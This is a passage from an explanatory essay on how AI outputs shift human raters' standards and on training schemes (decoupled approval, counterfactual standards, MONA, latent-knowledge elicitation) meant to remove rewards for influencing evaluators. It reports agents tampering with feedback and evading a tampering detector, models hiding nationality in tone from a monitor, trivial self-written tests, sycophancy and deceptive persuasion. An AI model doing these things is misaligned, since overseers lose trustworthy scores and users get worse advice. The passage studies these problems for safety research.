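The experiment had no later phase in which the aided workers labelled new excerpts alone, so it doesn't show a lasting change. An older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), checked whether reliance on suggestions grows. One group of annotators accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. The annotators also corrected many of the model's errors. They showed no sign of becoming more deferential, though two rounds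 is a short time.

### Judgments made before the AI answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closer to testing lasting change. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

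New participants then gave their own answer to each array, saw this network's answer, and could change theirs. The main measure was their initial answer, which was "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When faces are hard to classify, favouring the more common label improves a network's predictions. When trained on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards sadness, the network reproduced that tilt, but when trained on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every array as sad.

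In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

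In a further test, Glickman and Sharot showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, in which White men were heavily over-represented. Participants were then asked, with no AI output in view, which of six people was a financial manager. They had become more likely to pick a White man, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

These experiments are direct evidence that exposure to AI can change people's later judgments. But none of the participants were rating AI answers. The faces they saw disappeared after half a second, whereas a rater can reread medical advice. The experiments also lasted only a few hundred trials, while paid raters may work for months.

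### Criteria that form during the reading

Raters may also change what they look for. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners design checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

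*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) had experts and lay users set criteria for judging LLM outputs before and after seeing them. The outputs influenced both groups' criteria, including those of experts who had started with detailed criteria from their own field. The study does not show whether people had revised their standards or were just responding to those particular outputs.

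Some raters may have no settled standard to revise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of research showing that people often make up a preference when asked for one. They also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They expect judgments to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. According to *Constructive Alignment*, making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. If the same is true of raters, their standards would be most likely to change when they judge borderline answers.

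Researchers can test whether raters' standards change by asking them to rate the same item twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated an unchanged research idea in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, along with six AI-generated ideas each time. The unchanged idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that a person's score had to move about 4.4 points to be confidently classed as a real change. The importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

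Between the sessions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the next ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the rise in the unchanged idea's rating. They couldn't identify the cause of that rise. The participants might have adapted to AI-generated ideas or become familiar with the rating form. Either way, a company that compares this month's ratings with last month's could mistake more lenient raters for a better assistant.

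Raters can keep a bias even as their judgments change. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators' judgments shifted over three rounds, but throughout they tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

### Raters who use AI to do the rating

Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve ChatGPT's responses were fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Internal rules ban AI for this work and also bar the people who review contractors from using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Mercor, which supplies contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The report gives no overall rate.

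In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated responses. Six of the 44 had included such responses in their data without treating them differently. Because the survey covers written answers, it is more relevant to critiques of an assistant's advice than to simple choices between two answers.

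A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict hasn't necessarily changed her standards. The company has a different evaluator without knowing it. This can also make a model judge look more reliable than it is. Suppose a judge really agrees with human raters 70% of the time, but 30% of the supposedly human verdicts are copies of that judge's own. The measured agreement is then

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

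and the company may trust the judge with more of the scoring.

### How a change reaches the next round of training

For the health assistant, a gradual change in raters' standards could enter the training data as follows:

1. The company collects answers from the current assistant, most of them long and confident.
2. Raters read hundreds of these answers and get used to the style. A short answer that admits doubt begins to look careless.
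3. When they compare new answers, they choose the confident one slightly more often than they used to.
4. The company trains a new reward model on these choices. Nothing in the data shows that the raters' standards have moved, so the reward model treats the extra preference as information about quality.
5. The next assistant learns to be more confident, and raters read its answers in the following round.

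The other effects enter this process at different points. A suggested score on the rater's screen would influence her choice in step 3, and a rater who copies a chatbot would replace her own choice with the chatbot's. If raters' revised criteria go into a rubric, they affect every answer the company grades with it, including answers graded by people or models whose own standards never changed.

Glickman and Sharot showed part of this loop, from people to a network and back to people, but they used faces instead of written advice and didn't train another network on the changed judgments. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the wider process evaluator–policy co-adaptation and suggest that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

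Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens when such a loop repeats. People estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and also consult an AI system that pools everyone's beliefs. They treat the system as an independent source, although its answer already includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the system gives each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the system's. The group fails to converge on the truth if

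$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Each pass through the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by the left-hand side. If the left-hand side exceeds 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors come to outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1. Raters of health advice may be worse off than the people in the model, because they seldom receive new measurements of how patients did.

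Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, whose opinions converged on extreme views. Their evidence from real users is mixed, and they call it preliminary. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Less variety doesn't show that users' beliefs became false.

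### Does training reward the change?

These studies provide direct evidence that exposure to AI changes people's judgments, but not that training rewards a system for changing them. Glickman and Sharot trained their network to predict labels and programmed the dot algorithms by hand, so neither was rewarded for changing participants' judgments. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI system only pools what people believe.

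The five steps above don't need such a reward either. Confident answers win because raters prefer them in the current comparison. Training rewards an answer for changing the raters only if the answer gets credit for later scores. The case that training then favours changing people is based on theory and on simulations such as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender.

To test this, researchers could train two assistants with raters who stay for months. Each answer from the first assistant would get credit for its raters' later scores, while each answer from the second would get credit only for its own score. Both groups of raters would also score the same fixed set of answers at the start and end. If the first assistant's raters changed their scores on this set more, in the direction that raised the assistant's own scores, that would be evidence that training had rewarded the change.

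Developers could remove the incentive to change raters by stopping later scores from rewarding earlier answers, but raters could still get used to the assistant's style.

### When is a changed rater a better rater?

Changing a rater's standards can also be teaching. *Constructive Alignment* points out that schools and public health programmes shape people's preferences on purpose. The paper accepts influence from AI systems when, among other conditions, people would endorse the resulting values on reflection and those values are well supported by evidence.

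Suppose one rater thinks that chest tightness can't come from the heart if it goes away with rest. The assistant explains that this pattern is typical of angina, chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. She checks a medical reference, finds that the assistant is right, and starts to mark down answers that make her old mistake. Another rater has learned nothing new about hearts, but after months of reading confident answers, he now gives lower marks to answers that admit doubt.

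She has a reason that other people can check. But asking the two raters whether they endorse their new standards might not distinguish between them, because he may sincerely say that good doctors are decisive. Participants in the dots experiment couldn't reliably tell how much each algorithm had influenced them, but the researchers could tell who had improved because they knew how many dots had moved to the right.

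If the target is health, the company can make a similar comparison by asking both raters to mark old answers again and checking their earlier and later verdicts against the patients' diagnoses. A rater has improved if the later verdicts match the diagnoses more often, and has become worse if they match less often.

A rater can also learn to trust confident answers because they really are right more often. Suppose half of the assistant's answers are confident and 90% of those are right, while 70% of its hesitant answers are right. If training then makes every answer confident without making any more of them right, only 80% of confident answers will be right, and confidence will no longer help the rater tell good answers from bad ones.

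Raters can also become more accurate on average across AI systems while overrating one assistant. For example, an assistant that always gets drug doses right but often misses referrals might teach raters so much about doses that they stop looking for missed referrals. The company would therefore need to check whether raters still catch that assistant's typical faults.

An objective standard also can't show whether the assistant changed a rater's judgment honestly. Her ratings might become more accurate because the assistant made up a patient's death to frighten her into taking chest pain seriously.

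For some criteria, the right standard depends on how people will use the output. The practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have lowered their standards to suit the model or realised that the original rule was too strict. Relaxing it was a mistake if one wrong name would damage a database, but the looser rule may be better if a person will read the list and can ignore an odd entry. For a matter of taste, such as how warm an assistant should sound, there may be no fact about whether raters have learned to judge better or have got used to the assistant.

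## Can training be arranged so that influencing evaluators earns nothing?

If training scores each answer separately, an assistant gains nothing by making its raters more lenient later, but it can still gain by influencing the score of its current answer. Several research groups have tried to remove the reward for such influence, rather than improve evaluators' judgment, by changing what the evaluator scores, whose judgment counts, or which consequences the system gets credit for.

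### Scoring an action that the system didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant can raise its score by being useful, or by turning the user into someone who gives high ratings. In ordinary training, the supervisor scores the action the system has just taken, so an action that also interferes with the scoring benefits from that interference.

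In *decoupled approval*, the system performs one action and receives a score for another. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The system observes the current situation, $s$.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy. One is the action to perform, $a$. The other is the query, $k$, which the supervisor will score.
3. It performs $a$, which moves the world to a new situation, $s'$, and may disturb the scoring.
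4. The supervisor scores $k$ as a response to the original situation. The system receives this score along with any disturbance that $a$ caused.
5. Training makes $k$ more or less likely, depending on the score.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's undisturbed approval of the query and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the new situation adds to every score. The update is

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)$$

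Here $\phi$ are the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\phi$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. The last factor is the direction to move $\phi$ to make the query $k$ more likely, so a high score raises the probability of $k$.

The proof that the disturbance cancels out is short. Averaged over the possible actions and queries, the adjustment is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c_{s'})\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)\big]$$

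The second term splits into a product because the disturbance depends on $a$, and the system drew $k$ independently of $a$. Its last factor is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\phi(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s) = \nabla_\phi \sum_k \pi_\phi(k \mid s) = \nabla_\phi 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so no adjustment can make every action more likely at once. Adding the same bonus to every query's score therefore has no average effect on training.

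Suppose an assistant can either answer honestly, which the supervisor approves of at 0.7, or tamper with the scoring form, which the supervisor approves of at 0.3. Tampering adds 0.6 to whatever score comes next. The assistant can then receive four different scores:

| | Supervisor scores the honest action | Supervisor scores tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts honestly | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Assistant tampers | 1.3 | 0.9 |

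In ordinary training, the supervisor always scores the action taken, so the assistant receives only 0.7 for honesty or 0.9 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. Decoupled training uses all four scores. The honest action scores 0.4 higher in both rows, so its lead is the same however often the assistant tampers. The assistant still receives inflated scores, but the inflation raises the credit for honesty and tampering equally.

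Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling to having a supervisor score each proposed action before the system carries it out, when the action can't yet have affected anything. Decoupling gives similar protection without making the system wait for a score.

### Agents that could move their own scores

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

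| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval scores, before decoupling was added. An approval score reflects an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximises only the present score and has no reason to prepare future chances to tamper. Agents trained this way tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks, whose 6% rate must have been accidental.

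The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores came from a network trained on the game's true rewards, so the supervisor was accurate by design. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Decoupling is also harder for human supervisors because they have to imagine what would follow from an action that nobody took. This is less of a problem for written advice, since a rater can read an answer that the assistant never sent.

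### Answers that raise their own scores

The proof assumes that the disturbance is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves.

Suppose that tampering still adds 0.6, but only when the supervisor is scoring tampering. The honest action now always scores 0.7. If the policy tampers in a share $q$ of cases, a query about tampering scores on average

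$$0.3 + 0.6q$$

This is more than 0.7 whenever $q$ is above two-thirds. A policy that rarely tampers would learn to tamper even less, while one that usually tampers would learn to always tamper. Uesato and colleagues suspect decoupling can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

A persuasive answer is a harder case. Raters scored answer B, the confident account of strained chest muscles, at 0.85 and the more helpful answer A at 0.70. Decoupling would let the assistant send the man one answer while the rater scored another. But the rater has to read an answer to score it, and reading B misleads her. B would score 0.85 even if the assistant never sent it to anyone, so making B rare wouldn't help, and decoupled training would end with the same policy as ordinary training.

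Decoupling cancels the effect of some changes in a rater's standards but not others. If an answer puts her in a generous mood and she marks everything higher, the effect cancels out, but if it makes her favor confident answers, only those gain. Decoupling therefore protects against interference with the scoring as a whole, but it doesn't correct a rater who misjudges the answer in front of her.

### What evaluators would have said

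Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the system's aim to a judgment it had no chance to influence, and they illustrate this with an envelope. If people tell a system to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change its aim. If they tell it to maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. The third option is to maximise the one that *would have been* there in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what would otherwise have been there.

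In the general version, designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, which might be to do nothing. For each possible world $\mu$, the probability that a reward function $R$ is the right one becomes

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

where $h$ is a history of actions and observations and $\rho$ is the original way of learning from a history. The formula plays out the default policy in world $\mu$ and adopts whatever standard the evaluators would then have given. What the system really does appears nowhere in it, so any learning process becomes uninfluenceable.

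Armstrong and colleagues tried this in their small grid, where an agent can ask either of two parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Their default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer set the standard. The table gives each agent's expected score by that standard.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
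| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each replies independently, with either reply equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same thing, with either reply equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knew what the mother would say, but her answer didn't count until the learner walked over and asked her. The counterfactual learner went straight to the money. In the third case, the ordinary learner asked the father because he stood closer, and he disagreed with the mother half of the time.

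The mother's answer is correct here only because the designers chose a default policy that leads to asking her. With a different default, the father's answer would have been correct. The default policy must not itself manipulate anyone, and the system must know enough about the world to work out what would have happened under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would have to define many terms rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

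*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses the same approach and suggests that a safe default may be a good guide to what an unmanipulated user wants. But a user can be badly informed without having been manipulated. The method would also ignore anything sound that an evaluator had learned from the system, such as the rater's new knowledge that angina can go away with rest.

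For the health assistant, the method works better for criteria than for verdicts. A company could ask which criteria its doctors would have used if they had never seen the assistant's answers, and keep using those after the doctors had got used to its style. But a doctor who has never read answer B has no verdict on it, so someone would have to predict what she would think of its advice if its wording didn't sway her. Training could then reward the assistant for exploiting errors in that prediction.

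### Giving credit for one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines *multi-step reward hacking* as getting a high score through at least two steps that wouldn't have been enough separately. For example, an assistant might spend a week making a rater lenient and then benefit from her leniency. Misleading her with a single answer is *single-step reward hacking*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step plans by crediting an action with later rewards. At step $i$, it favours the action that maximises

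$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, replaces the sum with a judgment that the supervisor makes at the time:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps, so the supervisor considers long-term effects even though the training is short-sighted.

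Suppose the assistant asks the man with the tight chest about his family's heart problems before advising him. The question doesn't help him yet, but a rater can see that it will lead to better advice and approve of it immediately. The assistant can still learn to prepare for later steps if the rater can see why the preparation is useful. It gets no credit for preparation that helps in ways the rater didn't foresee.

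Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in how they assigned credit.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that was scored on those tests. The model was also rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a useless program could pass them. Under MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

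In the second setting, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor did not detect. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, this model's decisions got much worse, while those of the MONA model hardly changed.

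It is less clear that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third setting was a grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, but the agent can place another block in front of the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for neural-network agents from the original researchers' published data. With ordinary training, agents cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect supervisor, they cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

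### The price of short-sighted training

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the supervisor's forecast with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and the outcome became the approval score. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy detected the hint. They warn that a prediction market could fail the same way. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the supervisor would approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

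MONA therefore needs supervisors who judge a plan before seeing what it achieves. Hindsight simulation shows them the result first. Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, if other methods deal with single-step hacking. Hindsight seems more useful for an assistant that answers one question at a time, because the danger lies in the single answer. The choice is harder for an assistant that manages a patient's care for months, because judging by results would expose bad advice but also reward any hidden strategy that improved the measurement.

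MONA doesn't remove the incentive to persuade. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the system can still gain by controlling the approval it receives now. They give the example of making a human rater think that an action will have good results. They also say that the method can't solve sycophancy in individual answers, so it wouldn't correct the man's assistant for giving answer B.

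The method has other costs too:

- The system can't learn good strategies that its supervisor doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor scoring that move in advance would probably have rejected it.
- Developers have to choose the size of a step. If a single step is too large for the supervisor to evaluate, the system can do all its cheating inside it.
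- A system may still find a multi-step trick by accident if the first step also happens to score well.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend training current systems this way, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They were preparing for systems whose plans people could no longer follow.

Heath replaced the perfect supervisor in the camera game with a learned one. One model predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to cheating, and the approval score was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little opportunity to cheat,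 so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator

Under decoupling, counterfactual standards and MONA, the rater may still know less about the man's heart than the assistant does. She would be much harder to mislead if she could ask the assistant what it believed and rely on the reply. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of training a system to give such replies *eliciting latent knowledge*. The knowledge is latent because the people asking can't observe the facts themselves.

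Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the problem mathematically precise. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives what the system itself considers most likely. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $o$ what the system has observed, and $\Pr_A$ the system's own probabilities. The answer $y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y}$$

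A football referee who relies on his linesmen can be honest and still get an offside call wrong. If he were rewarded for each call that a faultless video review later confirmed, his best strategy would be to report what he believed. Rewarding true answers encourages honest ones, provided that somebody can check them. Proper scoring rules also require this check. Eliciting latent knowledge requires more, because the system must remain honest on questions that nobody will ever be able to score.

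Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The developers then want to use the system on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Two very different systems would have earned full marks in training:

- An *honest reporter* gives its own best guess about whether the code works.
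- An *evaluation simulator* predicts what the engineer would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The honest reporter and the simulator agree on every training example, because the engineer was right about all of them, but they disagree about subtle faults. The honest reporter would warn the developers about these, while the simulator would tell them the code was fine.

The health assistant could end up in the same position. Suppose doctors grade its answers about thousands of patients without making a mistake. It later meets a man whose symptoms any of those doctors would attribute to muscle pain, but it has good reason to suspect a heart problem. Its training scores don't show whether it will tell him about that suspicion.

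### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if the system can predict it, so that its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If there are learnable mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator, because the score rewards agreement with the evaluator and a system that gave its own view in those cases would lose points.

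The second theorem assumes that the evaluator judges perfectly throughout training. Even then, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data and the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally on that data.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One gives a point for the most likely true answer, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training, the same behaviour is best for both. A system that pursued the second goal everywhere would therefore make no errors in training and would go wrong only on cases the evaluator would misjudge. Feedback that depends only on behaviour can't distinguish it from a system that pursued the first goal, because the two behave identically in training.

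In this model, the evaluator forms a view of the right answer without any influence from the system, and the system scores a point if its answer matches. So even a completely independent evaluator wouldn't guarantee an honest system, because the system can learn to repeat the evaluator's mistakes without having caused them.

Developers might respond by adding the difficult cases to the training data. This works if evaluators can judge those cases correctly. If they can't, their mistakes enter training, and the first theorem applies to any mistakes the system can predict.

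Both theorems assume, for simplicity, that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that the system understands which variable a question is about. They also assume that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that questions ask only for the value of a variable, such as whether an artery is blocked, and not for an explanation. Friedl and colleagues suggest that relaxing the assumption of shared variables would create further difficulties, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the system had no concept matching the question.

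### What the theorems leave possible

The second theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. The theorem shows that a simulator *may* result, but gives no probability. Real training methods have tendencies of their own, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks learn simpler patterns first. For example, when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, it avoids some of the weaker model's errors. If telling the truth is simpler to learn than predicting a doctor's verdict, training might usually produce the honest reporter. For some errors the opposite seems likely, since "agree with the user" is a very simple rule.

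Evaluators' mistakes are also less harmful when the system can't predict them. Friedl and colleagues note that if the errors are noise, honesty may still be the best strategy, because the system's best guess about the verdict is its own view of the truth.

Harris and colleagues tried to use flawed evaluators by describing them to the model. In their main test, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether it was right. The simulated evaluator gave one point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly accepting it. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting it had never trained on.

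| | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with randomly shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions worked well, but the other three kept agreeing with the user, a split that the averages don't show. The second theorem would lead us to expect this from a method that improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because honesty already earned more reward than agreement in the lower half of the range, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. The researchers also knew exactly how suggestible each evaluator was, whereas a company whose doctors share a blind spot can't describe it in a prompt.

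The theorems cover only feedback on behaviour, so Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback on what happens inside a system. The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers in training, but they may compute them differently. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) study a related problem, where models give in to a confident user even though their internal belief hasn't changed. By altering internal features and observing the effect, they located ones that control a model's answer, stated confidence and caveats. They want reports to change in response to evidence but not pressure. In their tests, the same objection from a user counts as evidence if its source is reliable and as pressure if it isn't.

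Their benchmark has known correct probabilities, so it is possible to say how far a report should move, but nobody knows the correct probability for the man on the stairs. Using internal measurements as a training score could also create a new evaluator for the system to fool. The agent in the apple game learned to get past a detector that had caught every earlier case of tampering, and a model trained against a measure of its own honesty might learn to do the same.

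## What can institutions do to keep evaluators independent?

Besides changing how training uses a score, a company or regulator can change who does the scoring, who pays them and who checks their work. Economists have tested reforms like these on human auditors who had a strong reason to report what their clients wanted to hear.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take the measurements.

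The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
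- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories still under the old rules, soon after the auditors' visits. The auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings at these factories as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

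The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest firms.

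Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the re-checks, and without re-checks they could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. A tentative estimate puts the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require random assignment of auditors, but leave the fees to later guidelines.

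### What carries over to AI

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a false reading usually had a way to find the true one. A rater who prefers answer B, the confident account of strained chest muscles, sincerely believes it is better. The reform removed a financial dependence and gave auditors a reason to do the work, but neither change helps a rater who has done the work and been fooled. Wen and colleagues paid their raters more for correct verdicts, and the trained models still misled them. Re-checking medical advice is also harder than re-checking pollution readings. The colleges measured what came out of the chimney, which no argument from the factory could change, whereas a second reader of answer B reads the same persuasive text as the first.

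The lesson about money applies more directly to the company than to its assistant. During training, the company wants accurate ratings because errors make its product worse. Before a release, though, it may prefer a favourable report, and a testing firm that hopes for another contract has much the same incentive to provide one as the old auditors did. Random assignment and a central fund would therefore suit release tests better than everyday training.

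The flat fee in the Gujarat scheme covered the cost of a real measurement, and a company that wants raters to look up citations likewise has to pay for the time this takes. The scheme's re-checks were also unannounced. Factories knew the dates of ordinary audits and could run their filters on those days, just as an AI system that recognises a test could behave better during it.

### When a panel helps

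Companies often ask several evaluators and take the majority verdict. If each of $n$ evaluators is right with probability $p$, $n$ is odd, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Size of the panel | Majority right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
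| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

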